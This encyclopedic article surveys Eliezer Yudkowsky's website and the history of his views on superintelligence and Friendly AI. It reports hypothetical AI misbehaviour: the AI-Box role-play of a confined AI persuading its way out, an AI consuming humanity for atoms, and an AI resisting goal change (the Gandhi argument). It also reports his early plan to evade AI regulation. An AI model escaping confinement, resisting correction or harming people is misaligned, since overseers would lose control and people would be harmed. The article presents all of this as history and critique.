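# Yudkowsky.net: Eliezer Yudkowsky's personal website and the changes of view it records

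## What Yudkowsky.net contains and which pages it marks as out of date

Yudkowsky.net is the personal website of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who writes about AI and human reasoning. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* credits him with coining the term "friendly artificial intelligence". He does not work at a university and has no doctorate.

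The site holds only a small part of Yudkowsky's work. On the front page he sends readers to the blog LessWrong for most of his writing, explaining that he writes much faster in a blog format than in a formal one. He began blogging in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, which he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In March 2009 he founded LessWrong and, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, used his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. Yudkowsky.net mostly contains free-standing essays from the 2000s, along with his fiction.

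### The three sections

The front page describes Yudkowsky as two people with the same name, one concerned with rationality and the other with AI. The menu uses the same division and adds a third heading, "Other".

The featured essay under Rationality is "Twelve Virtues of Rationality", in which Yudkowsky begins with curiosity and ends with a nameless virtue that he calls the void. "The Simple Truth" is about what truth is. Two longer pieces explain Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The section also includes a survey of mental errors that may distort judgement about risks to the human species, and a cartoon proof of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. In the section's old introduction, Yudkowsky still hopes that his blog posts will become e-books "in the near future", although they have long since come out in book form.

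The Singularity section holds the AI essays. The most substantial is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which Yudkowsky recommends there for "much of my most recent views". Shorter pieces include a five-minute talk, a comparison of three schools of thought about the Singularity, an essay on the power of intelligence, and a defence of life extension, which argues that life and health do not become bad at some critical age. "The AI-Box Experiment" gives the rules of a role-play in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky asks whether very intelligent and long-lived minds would run out of things to enjoy. Two more texts appear under "Older Essays": "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a book chapter, and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", on what people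 might want a benevolent AI to do.

The "Other" section is mainly fiction. Its best-known item is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction that had received over five million hits when Yudkowsky wrote the entry. He allows anyone to use the characters and settings of his original stories, even in books for sale, and asks for acknowledgement. People may copy and distribute the essays with attribution, but may not alter the text.

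### The vocabulary of the AI essays

The word "Singularity" in this sense goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence to cause a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Yudkowsky (1999) adopted this narrow meaning in *The Plan to Singularity*, which defines the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. That intelligence could be an enhanced human brain rather than a computer program, and the definition doesn't depend on how fast computer chips improve. Other writers later stretched the word to cover all sorts of predictions about accelerating technology. Yudkowsky now advises readers of the Singularity page to forget the word, and on the front page he admits that the section's name is obsolete and that he has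 not got round to reorganising the site.

An intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s, is one way a Singularity might unfold. Human intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the five-minute talk, Yudkowsky illustrates this with devices that connect brains to computers. The people who use the first generation are smarter and design a better second generation, whose users design a better third. He considers an AI that rewrites its own source code the purest case. He compares the process to a pen balanced on one end, which falls the rest of the way as soon as it tilts. The comparison assumes that each gain makes the next one easier to get. The process would slow down if improvements became harder to find faster than the improved mind became better at finding them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*,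 a later and more technical paper by Yudkowsky, makes this its central issue, under the name "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and remarks that hardly anyone had tried to treat Good's thesis formally.

Such a process would start with a seed AI, the term Yudkowsky used for a program that is at first less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again, until it passes the human level. The process would end in superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human.

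Friendly AI is his term for AI designed so that its goals are benevolent and stay so. The goals need to last because a seed AI would rewrite itself many times. On the Singularity page, Yudkowsky uses an example to explain why they might. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and does not want them now. In the same way, a mind able to modify itself precisely would tend to keep its original motives. Yudkowsky presents this as a rough argument, and it assumes that the mind can predict the effects of its changes, as Gandhi can with the pill. A program that could not do so might lose its goals by accident. The argument applies equally to good and bad goals, so Yudkowsky concludes that the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself may decide the future of intelligent life that began on Earth. The research programme he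 describes on the page aims for a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself, including the part of itself that does the modifying.

### The notices that cover whole years

Yudkowsky has been online since he was young and has published several warnings about what he wrote then, with different cutoff dates.

On the front page, Yudkowsky asks readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", and adds, "I do not share his opinions." An older version of this notice had the same cut-off and joke, but called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" and added, "2002-2003 is an iffy call." On the Singularity page, he sets the cut-off a year later and considers "everything dated 2002 or earlier" to be "completely obsolete".

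The disagreement affects only a few texts, including some that the site still offers. The Singularity page's notice covers essays from 2002, the front-page notice does not, and the older wording was unclear. "Singularity Fun Theory", "The AI-Box Experiment" and "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" all date from that year. The AI-Box page has no warning of its own, and Yudkowsky lists it among the current essays. The Singularity page recommends it even though that page's notice, read strictly, marks it as out of date.

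Disowning an opinion means no longer holding it, whereas a text can become obsolete merely because a better one exists. None of the general notices lists the ideas that failed or what replaced them. Taken literally, the notices are also too broad. *The Plan to Singularity*, which falls well inside the disowned years, describes a self-redesigning AI that is recognisably the self-rewriting AI Yudkowsky describes as his work on the Singularity page. He kept the prediction that such a system is possible but gave up the belief that a superintelligence would do right of its own accord. He explains that reversal in a 2008 series of blog posts about his earlier views.

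He had begun marking his work as out of date well before he wrote these notices. A copy of *The Plan to Singularity* last modified in April 2001 already carries repeated warnings that much of the document is obsolete. The Singularity Institute now existed, so the advice on founding one was no longer needed, and Yudkowsky had come to think that a small private team might build a seed AI without the open-source project and the new industry that the plan called for. He kept the old strategy as a fallback. When he wrote this first notice, he still aimed to reach the Singularity quickly.

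### The notices on single pages

Yudkowsky is more specific when he comments on individual texts. "Singularity Fun Theory", dated 25 January 2002, is still online, but in a line above the essay he states that the Fun Theory Sequence, a later series of posts on LessWrong, has made it obsolete.

It discusses the fear, which Yudkowsky attributes to people who look forward to enhanced minds and very long lives, that such lives would be boring. He finds several fears mixed together. One is that a mind able to inspect and rewrite all of itself might see only mechanical repetition at the lowest level. Another is that a mind much better than ours at generalising might see all problems as the same problem. A third is that even a mind with neither trouble might use up the available fun in ten thousand or a million years.

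He answers the first fear by proposing to design the mind so that its own low-level workings do not trigger boredom, and points out that the human visual cortex does not get bored with processing images. He answers the second with the example of Rubik's Cube. Working out how to solve the cube for the first time is absorbing, and solving another scrambled cube afterwards is much less so. A four-dimensional version would seem like a new problem to a human but an old one to a superhuman mind. But the smarter mind can also understand problems that humans cannot, and Yudkowsky argues that each increase in intelligence opens up more new problems than it exhausts. His only evidence is a comparison between apes and humans, and he grants that he has no mathematical proof. The number of problems that one can write down grows exponentially with the length of the description, but the number that a given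 mind could understand, or would enjoy, may not.

Such a mind might still feel nothing when solving abstract puzzles, so the rest of the proposal concerns emotion. Humans take pleasure in a limited range of things, and someone who lived long enough would have eaten every good meal. Yudkowsky considers stimulating the brain's pleasure centre directly the least enlightened solution. He would instead connect emotional drives to an ever-growing supply of new problems, with rewards for partial steps as well as finished solutions. At the start of the essay he presents this as one sufficient kind of fun among possible others. Later he calls it "necessary and sufficient" without arguing for the stronger claim.

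He has more difficulty with altruism. Helping someone requires that they badly want something they cannot get alone, and a world without danger would offer few such occasions. He suggests elaborate social games with goals that some players can reach only with help, but leaves open whether the players would have to remain capable of some unhappiness for the help to count. He also concedes that if there is an objective morality, the concept of fun is probably beside the point and the essay irrelevant. Questions about objective morality had been central to his early case for building a superintelligence, and in early 2002 his argument still depends on how they are answered. The notice above the essay only directs readers to a successor and does not identify a mistake in any of this.

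*Bayes' Theorem*, Yudkowsky's beginner's guide to the rule, carries a similar but more emphatic notice. In an archived copy, he sends readers to a "vastly improved" guide on Arbital, a later site for explanatory articles, and insists that he means it. The mathematics has not changed, but he replaced the page because he had a better explanation and because several of the small interactive programs it relied on no longer run. He also links to an older copy in which most of them work.

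"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" is a chapter Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 for a volume called *Artificial General Intelligence*. It describes general intelligence as a stack of layers, from program code or nerve cells at the bottom, through the senses, concepts and single thoughts, up to deliberation. On the Singularity page, Yudkowsky says he no longer considers the theory useful for building an AI from scratch, but still considers it "a decent hypothesis" about how human general intelligence evolved. These judgements are compatible, since evolution may have assembled the human mind in a way that no engineer would need to copy. They fit poorly with the statement on the same page that everything from 2002 is completely obsolete, but the specific verdict is the better guide to what he thought of the chapter. He wrote that verdict no later than 2006, since in the same entry he expects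 the volume to appear late that year.

### Where the early essays were hosted

The essays that Yudkowsky disowns in the front-page notice are older than the present site. On 18 November 1996, in the message *Sites*, he announced two new web pages to a mailing list: "Algernon's Law", on enhancing human intelligence, and "Staring into the Singularity", which urged people to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. The archived message has lost its links, so it doesn't show where he first put the pages. By September 1998 both had addresses under the user name "sentience" at Pobox, an internet service he also used for e-mail. He listed these addresses in his signature on a post called *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*. Any move to Yudkowsky.net must have come after that, but its date is uncertain.

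The present site runs on WordPress, and the footers of several essays give an address at WP Engine, a company that hosts WordPress sites. "Staring into the Singularity" is not listed among the essays on the Singularity page or on the *Site Map*. People still read it after Yudkowsky had turned against it. In October 2005, the media consultant Laurel Papworth quoted its opening in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, with some puzzlement about how it related to her own field.

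The essay can now be read through the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, in a version titled *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* and dated 27 May 2001. Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced the essay in 1996 and twenty-one at the date of this version. Copies from 2000 onwards link to the Singularity Institute, which did not exist in 1996. Quotations from the surviving text are therefore reliable evidence of what he was willing to publish in 2001, but weaker evidence of what he wrote at seventeen.

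Other early texts survive because Yudkowsky let people copy them. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) permits anyone to mirror it as long as they omit nothing, mark any changes and link to the original. A public collection of old text files includes it, along with *The Plan to Singularity* and the April 2001 revision of *The Singularitarian Principles* (1999).

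## 1996 to 2000: the argument for building superintelligence as fast as possible

Between 1996 and 2000, Yudkowsky argued that people should create a smarter-than-human mind as soon as they could. At first he wanted a superintelligence to discover the meaning of life. Later he also wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, could destroy humanity. He dropped the policy of maximum speed in late 2002, and he now disowns the texts in which he argued for it.

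### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996 as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". He considered it futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and instead offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The idea of the Singularity came from Vinge. In 1998, Yudkowsky recalled reading a passage in Vinge's *True Names* about a point beyond which the world would pass human understanding, and deciding at once to spend his life on it. He published the essay a few months after reading the passage.

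The same announcement covered "Algernon's Law", which holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a simple change had helped our ancestors to reproduce, evolution would probably have produced it already. Extra neurons, for example, might make a person smarter, but as Yudkowsky points out in *Singularity Analysis*, the body has to feed them. The law therefore allows for enhancements that would not have helped our ancestors to reproduce, and the page included a guide to producing them with existing technology. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a mailing-list message of 2 December, Yudkowsky (1996) called this a "practical, proven method". In 1998 he conceded that the evidence he had witnessed was difficult to turn into a formal proof.

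The surviving copies of "Staring into the Singularity" are later revisions, but Yudkowsky's e-mails preserve some of the original wording. On 3 December 1996, in a second message with the title *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) quoted the essay's definition of smartness. The four parts of the definition are what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. All four depend on the mind's "semantic primitives", the concepts it handles as single units.

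On this definition, a problem's difficulty depends on the mind trying to solve it. A problem is hard if the mind has to assemble the solution from many small pieces, and easy if it already has the assembled piece as a unit. Yudkowsky imagined a step he called a Perceptual Transcend, in which the complicated structures of one generation of minds become the primitives of the next. A mind one such step beyond us would take in all of human knowledge in a flash, as we take in a picture. He thought enough computing power could bring this about, though he also said he had invented the idea in about thirty seconds. He called the resulting minds Powers.

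Damien Sullivan, another member of the mailing list, thought that belief in incomprehensible Powers was no more than religious faith. In *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, Sullivan (1996) pointed out that a person can act as a universal Turing machine, following any procedure a computer can, given enough time and memory. A Power might think faster and hold more in mind at once, but he compared that to the difference between an old computer and a new one. He argued that a broad-minded human with enough time and data could still understand whatever the Power understood.

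Yudkowsky (1996) replied the next day, in *Re: PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, with the example of a person who has lost the visual cortex and cannot even remember seeing. Such a person could understand an Escher picture only intellectually, as a puzzle about constraints. Similarly, a human with unlimited memory might need billions of lifetimes to trace something a Power invented offhandedly. He added that he also had a "totally irrefutable" answer, but that it was too early to give it.

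The Escher example supports only the claim that the Powers are incomprehensible in practice, which is weaker than the claim in the announcement. Sullivan had denied only that they were incomprehensible in principle. The weaker claim casts doubt on detailed predictions of life after the Singularity, and equally on Yudkowsky's own prediction that "the Powers will be ethical", which he defended in the message of 3 December.

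### The doubling series

In the essay's best-known passage, Yudkowsky states one trend in three ways: computing speed doubles every two years, every two years of work, and every two subjective years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. All three statements fit the same history as long as humans do the research. They give different predictions once AIs take over the research and run on the machines they have designed, because each doubling of speed then halves the calendar time that a subjective year takes. The passage begins with the same line in Papworth's copy and in Yudkowsky's version 1.2.5.

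In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AIs' speed doubles two years after they match human researchers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, so their speed would become infinite four years after they reach human level. Yudkowsky extended the trend in computing speed until it met an estimate of the brain's processing power, which gave him a date of 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

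*Nanotechnology*, a mailing-list message from November 1996, gives a version with numbers and recommends "Staring into the Singularity" for a fuller account. The message uses a doubling time of eighteen months, which shortens the final run from four years to three. The brain performs an estimated 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day 10^12. Closing that gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, which leads to 2021. Adding three years gives roughly the message's date of 2025. The essay's 2021 is therefore probably the year machines match the brain, with the Singularity a few years later. The message also calls these arguments "totally implausible".

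Papworth compared the forecast to a joke about Elvis impersonators, whose growing numbers, if extrapolated, would make them a third of the world's population by 2019. Yudkowsky's series has a mechanism behind it, which the joke lacks, but it holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. A simple calculation, not Yudkowsky's, shows how much this condition matters. Suppose each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the one before. Researchers who are now twice as fast then need *r*/2 times as long as they needed for the previous doubling. If *r* is below 2, the intervals shrink and add up to 4/(2 − *r*) years.

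| Work for each doubling, relative to the last (*r*) | Intervals in years | Time until speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Yudkowsky's case) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 … | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Never: speed goes on doubling every two years |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 … | Never: each doubling takes longer than the last |

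The steady doubling of the past does not show that *r* was 1, because the industry may have put more resources into each generation of chips. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky mentions that the cost of building a chip factory keeps doubling. Researchers who think a thousand times faster also still have to wait for factories to be built and experiments to finish, unless their tools speed up as well.

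Yudkowsky returned to the subject twelve years later in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), where he distinguishes a single improvement from a feedback loop. His example is a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays him $500 annually. If the man spends the $500, his income rises only once. If he reinvests the payments, and then the payments on those, his wealth grows exponentially. Yudkowsky puts chip engineers who merely use computers close to the first case. He guesses that if Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old machines, the doubling time would increase from eighteen months to about nineteen.

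For engineers who run on the chips they make, he writes the argument as a differential equation. Let *y* be the subjective time that has passed and *t* the calendar time. With human researchers, computing speed grows as *e^t*. With researchers running on the chips, it grows as *e^y*, and the speed of the chips is also the rate at which subjective time accumulates:

d*y*/d*t* = *e^y*, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*)

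Here *C* is a constant, and *y* goes to infinity as *t* approaches it. This is the old series in continuous form. Yudkowsky now adds that physics as we know it doesn't allow infinite computation in a finite time, so the curve must bend somewhere. He also allows for delays. A stall in chip research that would have lasted ten years with human engineers lasts ten subjective years with simulated ones, which is much less calendar time if they are running fast.

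The equation can also describe research that gets harder. If speed grows as the *k*th power of the accumulated work, the equation becomes d*y*/d*t* = *y^k*, and *y* reaches infinity in finite time only if *k* is greater than 1. The boundary, *k* = 1, corresponds to *r* = 2 in the table. In the comments, Hanson objected that growth factors can reinforce each other in a loop without producing accelerating growth, and that the model omitted things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky granted that most AIs would not take off and that such a process could stall "for a billion years" if its output was flat or bounded. Another commenter disputed the guess about Intel because modern chips are too complex to design without modern computers. Yudkowsky thought that clusters of old machines would suffice for most of the work, but allowed that simulating the physics of new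 chip technologies might be a problem.

Yudkowsky calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", mainly because the simulated engineers are faster than humans but no smarter. Even with a hundred years, a chimpanzee cannot do what a human does in ninety-five, and he regards better-designed minds as the interesting part of the problem.

### From faster minds to self-improving ones

By 1998, Yudkowsky had already shifted his focus from speed to self-improvement. *Singularity Analysis* relates three properties of a seed AI: its intelligence, its computing power, and how efficiently it turns that power into intelligence. If each gain in intelligence yields only a tiny gain in efficiency, self-improvement tapers off and the AI has reached a bottleneck. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process sustains itself. Yudkowsky calls the start of this phase the Transcend Point.

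Yudkowsky was answering Max More, a transhumanist philosopher who expected human-level AI but doubted that it would lead immediately to something vastly more intelligent. Yudkowsky considered this the best objection anyone had raised. He strengthened it by arguing that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and that any improving mind might get stuck at that level. Algernon's Law seemed to support this.

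His answer was that humans do not wire their own brains. A genetic program does that, and it is far less intelligent than the person it produces, so the stability of human intelligence is little evidence about an AI that can read and rewrite its own design. He also expected a machine with human-like understanding to have abilities that no human has. He imagined a combination of the chess champion Garry Kasparov and the chess computer Deep Blue, which could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and search a million moves in a fraction of a second. He thought a comparable gift for code would be even more useful to a programmer.

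Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would get stuck below human level until it understood its own architecture, and then quickly surpass humans. He repeatedly wrote that Max More could be right, and said a stall at human level would last ten years at most. The disagreement depends on how much efficiency each gain in intelligence brings, and he had no measurement of that.

### The argument from the meaning of life

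Yudkowsky's case that a superintelligence would be a good thing began with an analysis of goals in his message of 3 December 1996. He argued that we pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. The chain eventually ends in a goal that evolution or upbringing put there without justification. He defined the meaning of life as a goal that justifies itself. A superintelligence would question all its goals, so it would look for this one, and if such a goal existed, it would be the same for every mind. He warned against building in rules like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because they might backfire. He wrote that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether superintelligences ground people up for spare atoms.

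He later described a more elaborate version of the argument, which he dates to 1997. As Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs it, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome has a utility, or value, of zero. No choice is then better than any other, and this possibility drops out of the calculation.
3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is.
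4. Humans have argued about the question for so long that it is probably too hard for them, so they need a superintelligence to answer it.
5. Anyone who objects that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must believe either that this would be the right thing to do or that nothing is right. If nothing is right, there is no reason not to build it.

The second step can be written in symbols. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *D* how much better it would be, in that case, to build a superintelligence than not to. If life has no meaning, neither choice is better, so the expected advantage of building it is *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pD*. This is positive whenever *p* is above zero, so the size of *p* doesn't otherwise affect whether one should build.

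Yudkowsky warns that he doesn't trust this reconstruction, since memory is fallible and he could not bear to reread his old writings. Those writings agree with it on the main points. In 1998, he assigned a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless, then set that possibility aside because it "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations". In the message of December 1996, he had already written that the interim meaning of life was to find the real meaning by way of the Singularity.

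In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought of utility as a kind of substance that outcomes contain, with zero as its absence. In decision theory, only the differences in utility between outcomes matter, so the case where every outcome has a utility of 100 would cancel out just as the case where every outcome has zero does. Correcting this mistake therefore doesn't change the cancellation step in his argument. His more serious criticism is that he had thought of "should" as something that compels any mind that works it out, and had assumed without noticing that whatever compels an arbitrary mind is also what humans mean by "right".

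Without that assumption, the dilemma in the last step fails. It may be that human lives matter, that killing everyone would be wrong, and that nothing forces a superintelligence to care. This possibility doesn't cancel out of the calculation, because a great deal of value would be lost, and including it might well favor not building.

Yudkowsky also asks how he missed this, given that he was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments. He blames a double standard. He asked whether he was *allowed* to believe what he liked, but whether he was *forced* to believe what he disliked. Since he thought he had shown that the meaningless case could be ignored, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" exactly. He had also grouped morality with consciousness and the existence of the universe, as mysteries that he supposed were beyond human concepts and might involve unknown physics.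 In 2008 he concludes that vague ideas are acceptable while one is still searching for better ones, but that nobody should build a superintelligence on them.

By September 1998 Yudkowsky had noticed part of the danger but had not changed course. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he wrote that he had got "large chunks" of "Staring into the Singularity" wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking humans apart for their atoms. He accepted that his service to the cause might end in the painful death of everyone. He reasoned that humanity would die out eventually anyway, and asked whether it would be so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his commitment was fairly unaffected as these probabilities varied between 0 and 90 per cent.

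### Nanotechnology and *The Plan to Singularity*

At about the same time, he found another reason to hurry. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes growing up with the view that scientists and engineers had produced human progress while fearful people and regulators had obstructed it. In 1997 or 1998 he took part in a debate about whether people could defend themselves against molecular nanotechnology. Some fellow enthusiasts expected defence to be easy and talked of unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure computer networks, even though they can observe and control every bit. During the debate he realised for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth could die out.

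He did not reconsider the conclusions he had reached before he knew of this danger. He decided that people had to develop AI at full speed to have it before nanotechnology, which was what he had been planning to do anyway. In 2008 he treated this as a warning sign, since someone who keeps a plan after losing its original assumptions may be keeping it out of attachment. A race against nanotechnology could still be a good reason for haste, but only if superintelligence is the safer of the two technologies. Lara Foster, a commenter on the post, thought nanotechnology was safer. She expected a nanotechnological accident to kill thousands of people and lead to strict regulation, whereas an AI might seem benevolent until it was too intelligent to stop.

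*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 and 2000, sets out a strategy for winning the race. It defines success as the existence of at least one transhuman mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe, and failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. Billions of deaths would count as at least a partial failure. He considered AI the best means of success and nanotechnological war the most likely cause of failure, so he wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. He states that this is "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for developing AI before more destructive technologies, a distinction that matters in the later dispute over his forecasts. He thought AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly, but that nobody could count on having until 2020.

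Yudkowsky believed that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he planned for volunteers to develop the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone could read and improve, as programmers had done with the Linux operating system. An industry would then grow around it, starting with modest tools that helped programmers find errors and write software more cheaply. He regarded program code as the natural environment for an AI, and compared human programmers to blind people painting a picture one dot at a time. The tools would earn money, attract developers and be a step towards a program that could improve its own code. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced novel results in game-playing and circuit design.

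The early stages relied on a new programming language, Flare, for which Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design, and on a first AI, Chrystalyn, which he described as simply an idea. A nonprofit institute, starting with one or two full-time developers, would fund a prototype and later rent the supercomputers for what he called the Last Program.

In the plan, Yudkowsky also hoped for wealthy supporters in Silicon Valley, "no interference from politicians" and little attention from the rest of the population, though he doubted that this would last. He thought the ethical question of leaving ordinary people out was largely moot, because they would hear about the Singularity sooner or later. He proposed opposing any attempt to regulate AI development and evading any regulations that passed. He said supporters should keep copies of their work in several countries and be prepared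 to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI altogether, they might have to continue anonymously, with encrypted contributions.

Yudkowsky thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States, and he did not want to start hiding yet. But he had already dropped the idea of running the Last Program on computers all over the internet, mainly because it would have attracted public or government opposition. Evading the law is easier to justify if delay means extinction and a superintelligence can be trusted to do right. If it cannot be trusted, the regulations he wanted to escape might have been one of the few ways to stop a fatal mistake.

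## 2000 to 2026: the turn to AI safety and the dispute over his early errors

The Singularity Institute began as a project to build a superintelligence. Within a year of its founding, Yudkowsky had stopped relying on the idea that a smarter mind would be benevolent of its own accord, and treated benevolence as something programmers had to design. He concluded only in late 2002 that he did not know how to design it.

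### Friendliness as a design problem

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendly AI by its behaviour. Once a system is advanced enough to make plans in the real world, it should benefit people and not harm them, however much further it develops. Yudkowsky expected such systems to pass the human level quickly, so he ruled out any safeguard that depends on an AI being limited or misinformed. He also advised designers to assume that nobody can hold an AI by force, so the safeguard has to lie in the AI's own goals.

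He illustrates this with an imagined planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer. Given that shared aim, a Friendly AI in charge of traffic could check the facts and choose a side without being told which. Ideally, it would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was, and would redesign itself if a later researcher found a better philosophy.

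Yudkowsky also discusses a sceptic's story in which an AI is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the Solar System into computing hardware, killing everyone. He replies that the story works only because everyone who hears it knows that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. If an AI fully understood what the audience understands, there might be no need for compromises in the design. But a system could know exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue something else. In later work, Yudkowsky himself compares this to people, who know that natural selection favours having many children but mostly do not organise their lives around it.

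He wasn't yet asking anyone to slow down. Among the policies he considers, he marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support with a plus.

### Late 2002: "I'm not ready"

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how, in late 2002, Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and asked what they would have done if someone had built them. He concluded that they would have been fatal, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also refused to take comfort in never having had code to run, since he had fully intended to write it. He decided that he had to stop and say, "I don't know how to do this yet."

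He had known since 2001 that Friendliness was a problem, and he asks why that was not enough. One reason was that both lay audiences and other researchers respected people who were ready to write code, and he had absorbed the same attitude. He may also have been reluctant to delay something he thought so necessary. But the main reason he gives is that he had not felt, "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me." He accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he assumed that if humanity survived, the intelligence explosion would follow and the resulting AI would be too smart to go wrong.

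Until then, he had argued that going ahead at full speed was the wisest choice even with incomplete knowledge. He now rejected that reasoning because the best available option can still be lethal, and being the most careful project in a field is no protection if every project in it would fail. He also thought that people who don't know the rules can't estimate how much their ignorance will harm them. His new policy was not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

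Whether that policy is reasonable depends on how likely an AI is to be dangerous by default. One commenter objected that a demand for certainty could have delayed the water wheel. Yudkowsky's answer depends on his belief that very few of the possible designs are safe, so someone who builds an AI without understanding it would need extraordinary luck to get a safe one. If most designs were harmless, the usual approach of building, testing and correcting would be better.

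Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a different problem. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things, and that the solution would take longer to find than the first powerful AI would take to build. A group that waited for it would therefore probably not be first. Yudkowsky answered that engineers could not add Friendliness later, and that the problems of Friendly AI were those of general AI with the unstable solutions excluded. He also thought that nobody could see what the problem required while watching their rivals. Legg replied that a small group working on a harder version of the problem was still unlikely to finish first. At this stage, Yudkowsky had no way to make other groups wait.

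### What to aim for, and what could go wrong

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky asks what people should want a Friendly AI to do if they knew how to build one. He starts with a person choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The person picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense the person wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wish a volition. He proposes that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and that it act where those wishes agree.

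In 1996, he expected a superintelligence to discover a goal valid for every possible mind. In the new proposal, the goal comes from human minds, and an AI with a different origin would have no reason to find it. The proposal also keeps the programmers from imposing their present opinions on everyone else. Its assumption that the result will be "coherent" is a weak point, because better-informed people might still disagree, and the result could depend on how the AI carries out the extrapolation.

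In the chapter on global risk, which he had drafted by 2006, Yudkowsky explains why he expects failure by default. He argues that an AI's motives depend on its design, and that most possible designs have nothing like human motives. He therefore thinks people are mistaken to picture an AI as a sort of person and ask whether it would be kind or resentful. An AI could kill people without hating them, in order to use their atoms for something else. He distinguishes technical failure, in which the AI does not do what its programmers intended, from philosophical failure, in which it does what they intended but they chose the wrong goal.

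He also argues, by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, that the danger could arrive with little warning. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If one fission causes 0.9994 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, and if it causes 1.0006, it grows. The same might hold for improvements an AI makes to itself. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each one triggers. When *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, or about 1,700 when *k* is 0.9994. When *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A small technical advance could therefore have an enormous effect. However, nobody had measured *k* for AI, whereas physicists could measure the equivalent number for uranium.

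In the same chapter, Yudkowsky prefers strategies that a small group can carry out over ones that need everyone's consent. He considers a worldwide halt to a technology nearly impossible.

### The Gandhi argument

The argument about Gandhi and the pill generalizes to a mind that has the goal *U* and could adopt *V* instead. The mind judges the change by *U*, and a future self that pursues *U* will usually achieve more of *U* than one that pursues *V*, so the mind rejects the change.

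If this is right, it undermines Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction that a superintelligence would question all its goals until it found one that justified itself. A mind of the kind he now describes has no basis outside its goals for rejecting them.
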